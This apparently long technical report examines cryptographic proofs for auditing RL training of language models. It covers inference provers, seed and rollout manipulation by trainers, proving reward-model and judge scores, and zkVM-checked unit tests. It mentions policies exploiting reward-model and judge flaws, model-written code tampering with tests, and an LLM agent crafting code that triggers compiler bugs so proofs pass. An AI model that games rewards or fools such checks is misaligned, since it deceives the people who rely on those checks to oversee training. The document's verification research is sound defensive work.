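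The seed is a hash of the commitment to the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and a nonce (a random number that the client picks). A hash of the seed and the token's position gives the random number for that position. The server cannot adjust any draw without changing one of the inputs.

Sable's relation also requires the reply to end at its first stop token or at the declared maximum length. Without this rule, the opening words of any valid reply would also pass as a complete reply, so a server could cut its answers short. In RL, a trainer could change scores this way, for example by ending a reply after the model gives a correct answer but before it switches to a wrong one.

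A proof of one 16,384-token sequence involves about 600 billion intermediate values, too many to fit in the GPU's or host machine's memory. The prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time, first forwards to compute and commit to the values, then backwards to prove them, recomputing each layer's values when it needs them again.

A less obvious problem is that a prover can cheat if there are too many lookups. A lookup argument compares sums of fractions, and in a field with p elements, p copies of the same fraction add up to zero. In the field of 101 elements from the sumcheck example, a prover could use a forged table entry 101 times without changing the sum. The 16,384-token proof makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times the size of its field, so Solberg splits them into batches of at most 1.07 billion and checks each batch against its own counts.

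On one RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia GPU with 96 GB of memory, Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in 92.5 seconds. This costs about 6 cents at rental prices. Proving four such sequences together took 253 seconds, or 63 seconds each, because they share the work on the weights. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model in Solberg's own engine. For the 4,096-token sequence, it took about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version in a faster engine.

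These test sequences consisted almost entirely of prompt, with only 16 generated tokens at the end. RL rollouts are mostly generated text, and at every generated position the prover has to check a choice among 152,064 vocabulary entries, with about four lookups per entry. For a 4,000-token reply, that adds some 2.4 billion lookups to the 108 billion in the test proof, so proving should take only a few percent longer. Generating text, however, is much slower than reading a prompt. With Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, Solberg's engine generates 27 tokens per second for a single reply and 412 for a batch of 32, while the prover processes about 34. The overhead for batched rollouts would therefore be closer to 12-fold than 50-fold with this engine, though a faster engine would raise it.

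The integer model is noticeably worse than the original. On ordinary text, its most likely next token matches that of the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, compared with about 94% and 96% for two common 8-bit formats. Its perplexity is 8.3% higher. Test scores fall less, from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school maths problems. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap to the 8-bit numbers in the attention calculation and estimates that switching to 12-bit numbers would make a 4,096-token proof take 1.3 times as long.

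An agreement of 86.3% is far too low for a developer to generate rollouts with ordinary software and prove them with Sable afterwards. If the mismatches were independent, the two models would generate the same 20-token greedy reply only about 5% of the time. The developer therefore has to generate the rollouts with the integer model, which also affects training.

Sable does not provide zero knowledge either. Each proof reveals some values from inside the computation and opens the committed weights at 153 random places. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight. An RL run that trains only adapters reuses the same frozen weights, so with 1,000 rollouts per step and a proof for each, it would produce that many proofs in 19 steps. In a run that changes all the weights, each version appears in fewer proofs, but successive versions differ so little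 that an observer could probably combine what their proofs reveal.

The verifier also sees the prompts and replies in full. For a 4,096-token proof, it has to download 135 MiB and spend 19 seconds checking it. Solberg intends Sable for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle proofs of this size, and plans a second layer that would shrink the proofs and hide the weights.

### FlashProve

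Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026. Its main strength is that the model's weights can stay hidden. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and send each token through only a few. Each token therefore uses about 17 billion of the weights, and the prover only has to process those.

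*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The overhead per GPU is about 72 times, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. It also reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.8 MB and that a CPU can check it in 17 seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of GPU time.

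Hiding the weights limits how many times the prover can use a commitment to them. Each commitment takes 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. That is plenty for a model that stays the same for months, but an RL run that updates every weight would need a new commitment at each step, adding 39 minutes every time.

FlashProve proves much less about the reply than Sable does. The rate of 110 tokens per second counts tokens that the model reads. According to Solberg, a proof normally checks the choice of only one token, the greedy continuation of a 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but with a looser test than greedy choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as if it were complete. Pogorelec and Constantin both overstate what the default check covers when they describe FlashProve as proving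 that a model produced a particular reply.

The check is still useful for Anthropic's purpose. A customer who suspects that a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model can learn a lot from whether the promised model would have continued the text the same way. But in RL, a verifier needs to know that the trainer didn't pick among the many replies the promised model could have written.

Adding a full sampling check should not be difficult, because the pass over the window already computes the model's internal state at every position. The prover would mainly have to add the output scores and the choice of token. A system that combines FlashProve's zero knowledge with Sable's sampling proofs looks feasible, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have measured one on a model of this size.

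### Top-p and other sampling rules

Commercial services often use more complicated sampling rules than Sable's. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a design for these rules. Song is an independent researcher, and the project is separate from Anthropic's. The provider commits to the sampling rule and a secret sampling key along with the weights. The model runs in ordinary floating-point software, without modification, so the provider doesn't need a less accurate integer model. Once the reply is complete, the prover commits to a record of the computation and proves a random sample of it. The proof allows for a calculated rounding error. The largest reply proofs so far are for small models, such as a 450-second proof for one with 0.6 billion weights.

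Spot checks can only bound the share of tokens that break the rule. At Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and to catch a single altered token in a reply of 1,000, the prover would have to check nearly every position. A customer worried that the provider has substituted a cheaper model may be satisfied with a tolerance of 10%, because such a model would get far more than a tenth of the tokens wrong. But in RL, one token can decide the score. If the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the model answers 112, changing one digit gives the correct answer, 102.

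Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their total probability to reach p. In the three-token example with p = 0.9, the kept weights must total at least 0.9 × 6,157 = 5,541. "Yes" has a weight of only 4,096, so "no" is kept too, which brings the total to 5,603. With a random number of 0.95, plain sampling selects "maybe" because 0.95 × 6,157 = 5,849 is above 5,603, while top-p sampling selects "no" because 0.95 × 5,603 = 5,322 is between 4,096 and 5,603.

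To prove this, Song groups the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens. This avoids sorting the vocabulary by probability at every position, which is the obvious method but takes a lot of computation in a circuit. Because floating-point scores are slightly uncertain, the proof uses two versions of the kept set, one with the tokens that surely belong to it and one with those that possibly do.

Exact integers allow a simpler method. The prover names the last token that the rule keeps, then shows that every kept token ranks at or above it and every other token ranks below it. The prover also shows that the kept weights together reach the cut-off and would fall short without that last token. Solberg already uses a similar threshold to prove which 8 of 128 experts a token passes through in a mixture-of-experts model. Applying it to the vocabulary would take roughly one extra lookup per entry for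 each token in the reply. For a 4,000-token reply, that is 0.6 billion lookups, or about half a percent of the total in Sable's 4,096-token proof.

So top-p should add little overhead to an exact proof, but the declared rule must also specify how to break ties and whether the temperature applies before or after the cut-off.

### Who picks the seed

Even with an exact proof of every draw, a trainer who chooses the seed can choose the reply. Suppose the policy gives a 1% probability to a reply that recommends the trainer's own product. A trainer who tried 460 seeds would have a 99% chance of finding that reply, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.99^460, or about 1%. The trainer could then prove only the successful attempt, and the proof would be valid. The attack also takes little compute, because the failed attempts only have to be generated, not proved. If proving a reply takes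 50 times as long as generating it, generating 460 replies takes about as long as nine proofs.

The seed therefore has to come from outside. Sable's seed comes partly from the client, but an RL run has no client. The verifier could supply the seed, or the trainer could use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. FlashProve-Next combines a nonce from the client with one from the provider, and Song explicitly leaves the provider free to retry its own nonce. An RL version would have to drop the provider's nonce or fix it in advance.

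The trainer also has to commit to the weights, prompts and settings before it learns the outside number. Sable's seed depends on the prompt and the decoding settings, so a trainer who already knows the number can get a new seed by adding a space to the prompt or raising the maximum length by one token.

It is safer to release a new outside random number for each step, after the trainer has committed to that step's weights, than to release one at the start for the whole run. A single number would be enough if the run went exactly to plan, but developers often change settings such as the learning rate partway through. A developer who knows all the future random numbers could try many small changes and keep the one that leads to the rollouts they want. Releasing a number at each step need not slow training much, since only the commitments have to be ready before each release, and the trainer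 can produce the proofs later on other machines.

A trainer who dislikes the draws for a step could also claim that the machine crashed and ask for a new number. Solberg describes the same problem with servers that refuse to answer until they get a favorable nonce, and suggests counting refusals or sending nonces only to servers that have committed to answering. In RL, a restarted step could reuse its old number.

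If a trainer finds a way to retry, the damage depends on how many rollouts share a seed. If each rollout has its own seed, the trainer could fill nearly the whole batch with the preferred reply by making 460 attempts per rollout. If 1,000 rollouts share one seed, the trainer can only choose between complete batches. When half of all rollouts normally have some trait, the best of 1,000 batches would have it in about 55% of them. The trainer would have to generate a thousand times as much text for this modest shift, though such shifts could add up over hundreds of steps.

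### Proving that no rollout is missing

Outside seeds don't stop a trainer from leaving out replies, and checking individual replies wouldn't reveal the missing ones. Leaving out replies also changes how the rest affect the weights. In the earlier example with two correct and two wrong replies, dropping one wrong reply lowers the advantage of each correct reply from 2/3 to 1/2 and that of the remaining wrong reply from −2/3 to −1.

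To prevent this, the recipe can number the rollouts in advance. It might specify that step 500 uses 128 particular prompts with 16 rollouts each, and that the random numbers for rollout 7 of prompt 30 depend on the seed and the numbers 7 and 30. This fixes 2,048 replies, and the proof of the update has to show that the update used each of them exactly once. Sable's batches already work partly like this, because one seed covers the whole batch and each reply has its own share of the random numbers. But all the prompts in a batch must have the same length, and so must all the replies. RL rollouts vary widely in length, so a trainer would need padding or a separate proof for each rollout, plus a check that all 2,048 are included.

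Some recipes drop rollouts on purpose. DAPO, a 2025 RL recipe for reasoning models, uses a technique called dynamic sampling. It discards a prompt if its rollouts are all correct or all wrong, because their advantages are then all zero, and tries new prompts until the batch is full.

A proof can allow for this filter, because the filter is a function of the scores, but it must also cover the discarded rollouts. Otherwise, the trainer could discard any inconvenient prompt by claiming that the model had answered it correctly every time. If the filter removes 40% of prompts, the software has to try about 213 to fill a batch of 128. At 16 rollouts per prompt, the prover has to prove the sampling and scoring of about 3,400 rollouts instead of 2,048, although the discarded ones need no backward pass. The recipe also has to fix the order of the prompts and require the software to stop once the batch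 is full, because a trainer with surplus prompts could choose among them.

Filters that depend on timing are harder to handle. Suppose a training system starts 2,500 rollouts and updates the weights when the first 2,048 have finished, so that a few very long replies don't hold up the rest. Which ones finish first depends on the hardware and its workload, which aren't part of the computation, so the trainer could claim any order. A provable recipe would need a rule based on the replies themselves, such as dropping every reply that reaches 8,000 tokens, and the prover would have to show that each dropped reply reached that length.

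A few rollouts may be impossible to prove. Sable's integer model is undefined when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range, and an honest prover then has to abandon the proof. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the model if its weights are open, but if they are secret, outsiders can't tell a genuine failure from an excuse to drop an unwanted rollout. A developer who keeps the weights secret would need an integer model that is defined for every input, or a way to prove that the failure occurred.

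## VRMaaS: proving a reward model's score

After proving that the policy generated a reply, a trainer has to prove the reply's score. This second proof is easier than the first when a reward model produces the score. The reward model processes the prompt and reply in one forward pass, and a final layer called the reward head converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The model generates no text, so the prover doesn't have to prove any random sampling.

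*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), short for verifiable reward-model-as-a-service, presents a prover for this pass, built by the group behind VeriLoRA. The paper describes a marketplace in which workers submit replies, an outside company scores the replies with a private reward model, and a payment service pays according to the scores. The company could save money by running a smaller model than it promised, or it could return a score computed for a different reply.

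### What VRMaaS binds to a score

The company first converts the reward model to integer arithmetic and records every operation of the forward pass in order. The proof combines sumcheck and lookups as VeriLoRA does, and openings of a commitment show that the weights belong to the registered model. The verifier then checks the score together with five other items:

| Item | What it fixes | Bare proof after a swap |
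|---|---|---|
| Score | The output of the reward head | Rejected |
| Request ID | A hash of the service, the customer, fingerprints of the prompt and reply, a nonce and a service rule | Still valid |
| Weight commitment | The registered reward model | Still valid |
| Configuration ID | The number scales, lookup tables and permitted ranges | Still valid |
| Verifier ID | The version of the checking software | Still valid |
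| Operation order | The sequence of steps in the proof | Still valid |

The last column comes from a test on two toy models, with one and two layers. Liao and colleagues took a bare inference proof, which shows only that some computation produced the score, and altered the proof and the details that accompany it. The proof failed when they changed the score or the proof itself, but stayed valid after the five other changes in the table and when they replayed an old proof for a new request. A company that promised an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore run a 1-billion-parameter model, produce a valid proof of that computation and label the result with the larger model's commitment. With VRMaaS proofs for full-size models, the verifier rejected all 13 kinds of tampering and accepted the untouched proof.

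Any proof system can include these items in its relation, and Sable's already includes the weights, the decoding settings, the prompt and the reply. The comparison therefore shows little about cryptography, but it does show how much a developer can leave out of a relation and still truthfully advertise a "proof of inference".

### What a score costs to prove

On one A100, a complete proof for a 1-billion-parameter reward model took 49.8 seconds with a 256-token input and 94.3 seconds with a 1,024-token input. At 512 tokens, it took 122.9 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 206.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. Checking a proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Liao and colleagues give no total for the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, but showing that its weights matched the commitment took 198 seconds alone, so a complete proof would probably take four to five minutes.

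That matching step takes the most time in every case. In the slowest complete run, it takes 155 of the 206 seconds, while proving the forward pass takes 21. The prover has to repeat the matching step for every score because the points at which it opens the commitment depend on the request.

In RL, each rollout needs its own score. In the earlier example of a step with 2,048 rollouts, separate proofs at 206 seconds each would take 117 GPU-hours. VRMaaS has no batch mode yet, but since all the rollouts go through the same frozen reward model, a batch prover could share the matching step among them, much as Sable shares the work on the weights among four sequences. That would leave about 51 seconds per rollout, or 29 GPU-hours for the step.

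Much of the remaining time is probably due to the implementation. On a different GPU, Sable takes less than half as long for a model four times as large and a text eight times as long. A reward model is the same kind of network with a different last layer, so Sable's methods should also work for reward models.

The proofs can be generated after training, but the trainer needs the scores before it can update the weights. VRMaaS takes 11.1 seconds to run the 8-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens in integer arithmetic, not counting the time to generate a proof. At that rate, scoring 2,048 rollouts one at a time would take 6.3 GPU-hours. A usable system would need a much faster integer engine.

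### Tying the score to the sampled reply

The VRMaaS proof leaves out the first steps of running a reward model, a gap that matters more in RL than in a marketplace. A reward model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The proof covers neither step and starts from embeddings that the prover supplies. The prover also supplies the position of the last token, where the reward head reads the score.

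The request ID contains a fingerprint of the reply, but nothing in the proof connects that fingerprint to the embeddings. Every check would pass even if a trainer put rollout 7's fingerprint in the request ID and fed the reward model a better reply. The checks would also pass if the trainer searched for and used embeddings that match no text but produce an enormous score, or if it placed the "last token" just before the reply goes wrong.

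Sable's approach closes most of this gap. Its relation refers to token numbers, and the prover shows that each token's embedding is the row for that token in a committed table. If the policy and the reward model use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), one commitment to the reply's token numbers can serve both the sampling proof and the scoring proof. The trainer then cannot change the text between sampling and scoring, and the reply can stay hidden. The ID would contain the step, prompt and rollout numbers instead of a customer's request.

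If the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, the scoring software has to decode the policy's tokens into text and retokenize it, and the proof has to cover this conversion. Skipping the conversion changes the scores. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compare scores for the same rollout when the reward model receives token IDs directly and when it receives decoded, retokenized text. They found that training can exploit the difference, raising the direct score without a matching rise in the retokenized score. The relation therefore has to specify how a reply reaches the reward model, including any template the software wraps around it.

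Auditors don't see the text or the full weights, but they see the values the prover reveals when it opens the weight commitment. As with Sable, the leak grows with every proof, and an RL run might produce hundreds of thousands of proofs against the same reward model. Liao and colleagues suggest using a commitment that hides the opened values, but their prototype doesn't have one.

### When rounding reverses an advantage

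The integer model only approximates the original reward model. Liao and colleagues gave both models 200 pairs of replies in each of 12 settings, and the models preferred the same reply in 93.5% to 99% of pairs. Agreement was worst on long texts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score error grew from 0.11 at 128 tokens to 2.33 at 1,024, which was enough for the prototype's rules to flag the configuration as too coarse.

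A small error can reverse an update when two scores nearly tie. Suppose the policy writes two replies to a prompt, and the original model scores A at 2.01 and B at 1.99. The integer model is off by less than 0.1 on each and gives 1.93 and 2.05. GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares replies to the same prompt, subtracts the average score and, in its usual form, divides by the standard deviation:

| | Original score | Advantage | Integer score | Advantage |
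|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.01 | +1 | 1.93 | −1 |
| B | 1.99 | −1 | 2.05 | +1 |

Training now makes B more likely instead of A, and a small score gap doesn't make the update any weaker. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when there are two replies, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference, so a gap of 0.02 counts as much as a gap of 20.

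In larger groups, the damage depends on the other scores. If two more replies score 5 and −1, the standard deviation is about 2.1, and the advantages of A and B change from roughly 0.005 and −0.005 to −0.03 and 0.03. They still change sign, but the effect is tiny. The risk is greatest when all the replies in a group score about the same. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where reward models often give similar images almost identical scores, and dividing by the standard deviation turns small errors into large advantages.

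A trainer has to train on the integer scores from the start, because if it used the original scores for the update, the proved scores would imply a different update. The integer model is then the declared reward model, so its disagreement with the original no longer affects the proof. Developers already accept something similar for speed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), production systems score rollouts with quantized reward models (rounded to fewer bits, usually eight).

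Whether the integer model is still a good reward model is a separate question, and benchmark accuracy is a poor test of it. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded the weights of eight reward models to four bits. One model's preference changed in 119 of 2,985 pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 changes were for the worse and 59 for the better. Across six of the models, the preference changed in 1.1% to 12.3% of pairs, mostly near-ties and mostly in the smaller models.

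A reward model's errors also matter more in RL than on a benchmark, because training favours whatever scores well. When Shewale and colleagues tested wrong answers written to be persuasive, one rounding method raised the rate at which these answers fooled the smallest model from 5.9% to 10.5%. A different method made some models harder to fool. A developer would have to run such tests on the exact integer model it declares, with texts as long as its rollouts. Near-ties don't explain every reversal. In one VRMaaS test, the original model scored two replies at 25.75 and 24.13, and the integer model scored them at 26.97 and 28.17.

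### Judges that write out their reasoning

Many developers use a language model as the scorer. Some prompt an ordinary model to act as a judge. Others train a generative reward model, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as writing a free-form judgment before giving a preference. In the *R-Align* (2026) definition, a fixed parsing function then extracts the verdict from that text.

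To prove such a score, the trainer must prove that the judge model's reply was sampled with the prompt and rollout as input, and that the parser found the verdict in that reply. The judge's seed, like the policy's, must come from outside the trainer, or the trainer could try new seeds until the judge approved a bad rollout. Greedy decoding prevents this because the judge's reply no longer depends on a seed.

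Ordinary scoring scripts also contain rules that a trainer could abuse. One judge in *RMGAP* (2026) writes a score from 1 to 10, and the script searches the text for it. If the script finds no score after three attempts, it assigns a 5. A trainer who dislikes a score of 2 could claim that all three attempts failed. The prover therefore has to prove every failed attempt, each with its own seed, and show that none of the texts contained a score.

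The judgment may well be longer than the reply it assesses. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a judge that was trained with judgments of up to 12,000 tokens and then supplied the rewards for 90 steps of RL. If the batch size of 512 is the number of prompts, with eight replies to each, that run needed about 369,000 scores. Proving the judgments could easily take more work than proving the rollouts.

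A judge that answers immediately takes far less computation to prove than one that reasons first, because its verdict is a single token from one forward pass. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of both kinds to compare stories and used them in online DPO. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the ones that answered immediately produced better policies at their peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and another language model did the final grading, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. It does suggest that a developer who picks the judge that is easier to prove won't necessarily get a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded pairs whose verdicts cancelled out,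 so a proof of this procedure has to cover two verdicts for every pair, including the discarded ones.

A judge's verdict doesn't require random sampling. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes judges that sample "True" or "False" for each criterion on a list and award points for "True". But a scorer in *RMGAP* uses the log-probability of "YES", which the prover can read from one teacher-forced pass.

The judges in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) write and run code while they reason, so the proof also has to cover that code's execution. When the judge is another company's model, the trainer doesn't have the weights and so can't prove the judge's verdicts. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the rewards for factual questions came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so only OpenAI could prove GPT-4o's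 verdicts.

### Correct scores from a bad reward model

These proofs all show that a declared scorer produced a score, but not that the score was deserved or where the human labels behind the scorer came from. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that empty symbols and nonsensical replies can get LLM judges to mark an answer as correct. If a policy learns to exploit this, every proof in the run will still pass.

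A developer could also prove that the committed reward model reached a certain accuracy on a public test set, which would require only more scoring proofs. But a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In experiments from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranked every pair of replies correctly but gave them very similar scores trained a worse policy than less accurate models did.

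## Answer checkers and unit tests run inside a provable virtual machine

Many RL runs score replies with a programmatic verifier instead of a reward model. These "verifiable rewards" come with no cryptographic guarantee, so a trainer who reports a score of 1 gives outsiders no evidence that the verifier ran, or that it ran on the right reply.

The trainer can prove a checker's result by running the checker in a zkVM, a virtual machine that proves it ran an ordinary program correctly. Proving a short checker takes a fraction of a second, but a test suite can take longer to prove than a reward model.

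### How a zkVM proves a program

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes the usual workflow. A developer writes the program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a simple processor, usually RISC-V. Each instruction does one small thing, such as adding two numbers or reading a value from memory. The zkVM runs the program and records a trace with one row for every instruction it executes. The prover then shows that each row follows the processor's rules and that each memory read returns the value last written there. The verifier receives the proof, a fingerprint of the compiled program and the program's public output, which here would be the score.

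The rules for each row are equations in a finite field, where arithmetic works differently than on a 32-bit processor, so the circuit splits numbers into bytes and uses lookups to check that each piece is in range. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a missing check in OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. OpenVM split the constant 4,095 into 255 + 15 × 256 but didn't check that the second piece was below 16. A dishonest prover could replace the 15 with 31, making the constant 8,191, and still produce a valid proof. Wen and colleagues also found 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, which the developers have since fixed.

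### What a million cycles cost

Developers measure how long a program runs in cycles, roughly one per instruction. OpenVM 2.0 Beta proves 19.4 million cycles per second on one RTX 5090, an Nvidia GPU (Sun, 2026, *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*), so a million cycles take about 0.05 seconds. Boundless, a marketplace for proofs, gives a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles, or 0.004 cents per million.

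These are the developers' own figures, although Sun used an adaptation of a standard processor benchmark. In 2025, ZKsync reported that its Airbender zkVM ran at 21.8 million cycles per second on an H100, compared with 3.45 million for SP1 and 1.1 million for RISC Zero. However, the test program only computed Fibonacci numbers, and the figures leave out the work of combining proofs. The Ethereum Foundation ignores such toy programs in its own benchmarks. Speeds are rising quickly. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a preview of the next OpenVM version was about 1.7 times as fast as OpenVM 2.0 on blocks of Ethereum transactions.

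An ordinary processor core runs about 3 billion instructions per second, so one GPU proves a program roughly 150 times more slowly than one core runs it. The true overhead is larger, because a GPU can do far more arithmetic than a core. Rothblum, writing for SP1's developer, estimates this overhead at four to six orders of magnitude for general-purpose zkVMs.

Short programs also have a fixed proving overhead. *Prezta* (2026) reports that even an empty program takes 32,768 cycles and 3.8 seconds to prove in RISC Zero, mostly because the machine must set up its memory.

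### Comparing a final number

For the prompt "17 × 6", the checker has to confirm that the reply's tokens match the commitment from the sampling proof, turn them into text, find the final number and compare it with the committed answer, 102.

A 4,000-token reply has about 16,000 characters. At ten instructions per character, decoding and searching it would take 160,000 cycles. Hashing the tokens to check the commitment would add about a million, though most zkVMs have a dedicated hashing circuit that greatly reduces this. Even without such a circuit, each reply would take about 0.06 seconds to prove. Proving the 2,048 rollouts in the earlier example would take two minutes on one GPU and cost about 10 cents at the Boundless price.

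The trainer should prove these checks in batches, because the fixed overhead alone would take more than two hours if each rollout had its own RISC Zero proof.

Decimal answers need more care because scoring scripts often convert them to floating-point numbers and accept a small difference. SP1 has no floating-point instructions, so software must imitate each operation with many integer ones. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) measured the effect on a program for choosing investments. Numerical evaluation took 17% of the time on an ordinary processor but 74% of the zkVM cycles, while the share for sorting fell from 20% to 5%. The ratio of numerical work to sorting was therefore about 17 times higher in the zkVM. A single comparison would add little computation, and a checker can often avoid floating point. For example,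 it can compare 0.5 with 1/2 by treating 0.5 as 5/10 and confirming that 5 × 2 = 10 × 1.

### Checking algebra with a mathematics library

If the known answer is x² + 2x + 1 and the model writes (x + 1)², a text comparison would reject the reply even though the two are equal. Scoring scripts therefore often use a library such as SymPy, which can simplify the difference between two expressions and test whether it is zero.

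SymPy runs in Python, so the zkVM program would have to include a Python interpreter. Nobody appears to have published a cycle count for checking an answer with SymPy this way. If loading the library and comparing the answers took half a second on an ordinary core, the check would use about 1.5 billion cycles, which would take 77 seconds to prove and cost 6 cents. Proving the checks for 2,048 rollouts separately would take 44 GPU-hours and cost $123. Proving them in a batch would be cheaper because the library would be loaded only once.

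A specialised checker could take thousands of times less computation. To compare two polynomials, it can evaluate both at a random point, as in the sumcheck protocol. With x = 10 and arithmetic modulo 101, both expressions above give 20, while the wrong answer x² + x + 1 gives 10. In a large field, a wrong polynomial would almost never pass if the trainer couldn't predict the point when the reply was generated. But this method doesn't cover square roots or trigonometric functions. The developer would also have to train with the specialised checker, because SymPy might give some replies different scores.

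The prover can also save work by supplying a derivation showing that the answers are equal, so that the program only has to check its steps. This works for a score of 1 but not for a score of 0, because a trainer who wanted a correct reply to score 0 could withhold the derivation. In RL, the proof has to cover failures as well as successes, since both affect the advantages.

### Running code that the model wrote

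A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. If the task is to write a function that reverses a list, one test might pass it [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns [3, 2, 1]. The model's code might crash, run forever or tamper with the tests, so training systems usually run it in an isolated environment called a sandbox, with a time limit.

A zkVM has no operating system, so code that opens a file or starts another program won't work unless the developer provides a substitute. Crashes are a bigger problem. As Tan and colleagues explain, a zkVM program that crashes publishes no output, so the prover can't prove the expected result. But a reply whose code crashes should score 0, and the trainer has to prove that score. The simplest solution is to make the zkVM program an interpreter that reads the code the model wrote as data. If that code fails, the interpreter catches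 the error and publishes a 0.

If the reply is written in a compiled language such as C, the trainer also has to prove the compilation. Otherwise, it could test a program unrelated to the reply. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) ran a small C compiler inside RISC Zero. On a machine with two older GPUs, compiling a randomly generated program took a median of 79 seconds with a proof and 9 milliseconds without one.

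Proving time varies widely between tests. A suite that takes 0.2 seconds on an ordinary core needs about 600 million cycles, or 31 seconds of proving. A reply that loops forever takes far longer, because the prover has to show that it was still running when it reached the limit. If the limit is equivalent to ten seconds, that takes 30 billion cycles, which is 26 minutes of proving and $1.20. If a tenth of 2,048 rollouts did this, proving them would take 88 GPU-hours and cost about $246 in a single training step. The developer can therefore save a lot of proving time and money by setting a low limit.

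The work of proving a run also has to depend on how many steps the program actually takes. *zkStruDul* (2025) notes that if the prover builds one circuit for the maximum number of steps, every run takes the maximum work to prove, even when the program stops early. Proving one step at a time, with each proof also checking the previous one, avoids this.

Reward models fall in the middle of this range. Liao and colleagues need 206 seconds to prove a score from an 8-billion-parameter model, and batching might reduce that to about 51. In 51 seconds, the GPU in Sun's test can prove about a billion cycles, or a third of a second of ordinary computing. Matching a number takes about a thousandth as many cycles, a SymPy check takes roughly as many, and a runaway program takes 30 times as many.

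### Replacing the clock and fixing the tests

A time limit in seconds makes the score depend on the machine, so s = Score(x, y) has no definite value. If the limit is two seconds and a correct program takes 1.9 seconds on an idle machine and 2.1 on a busy one, the same reply can score 1 or 0, and a trainer could claim whichever score it preferred.

Replacing the time limit with a limit on the number of steps solves this. Two seconds might become 6 billion instructions, which any machine would count the same way. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, already has a limit of this kind that counts memory allocations instead of seconds. A step limit changes the reward slightly, since a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory can use many seconds but few instructions. The training software therefore has to apply the same limit during the run.

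Model-written code can behave unpredictably in other ways. For example, Python may list a set's members in a different order on each run unless the developer fixes a seed. The results of a multithreaded program can depend on which thread finishes first. A provable checker has to fix the seed, run one thread at a time and supply the same files and clock readings on every run, but it can't make a live website return the same response each time.

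The developer also has to commit to the interpreter, the library versions, the step limit and the tests before training starts. Otherwise, it could see the replies first and then write tests that its preferred reply would pass. The developer can keep tests hidden by publishing a single hash that covers all of them. The zkVM program then takes the tests for each prompt as private input and checks them against that hash. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives a precise grading rule that names exact versions of its checkers, ties each check to a hash of the problem and limits the size of every submission.

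A zkVM proof refers to the compiled program, so a compiler bug can produce a valid proof of a different computation from the one the auditor reviewed. Tan and colleagues tested 88 known compiler bugs, and 48 of them caused wrong outputs on SP1. Existing programs rarely trigger such bugs by accident, but an LLM agent wrote innocent-looking changes that triggered them in 11 of 20 projects, for about $40 per project. In four cases, the program published a wrong output. One of these programs, a photo editor, returned the original image as the darkened version.

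Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker can contribute code but doesn't control the compiler. An RL trainer might also control the compiler, so an auditor should choose a compiler without known bugs, build the checker independently and confirm that its fingerprint matches.

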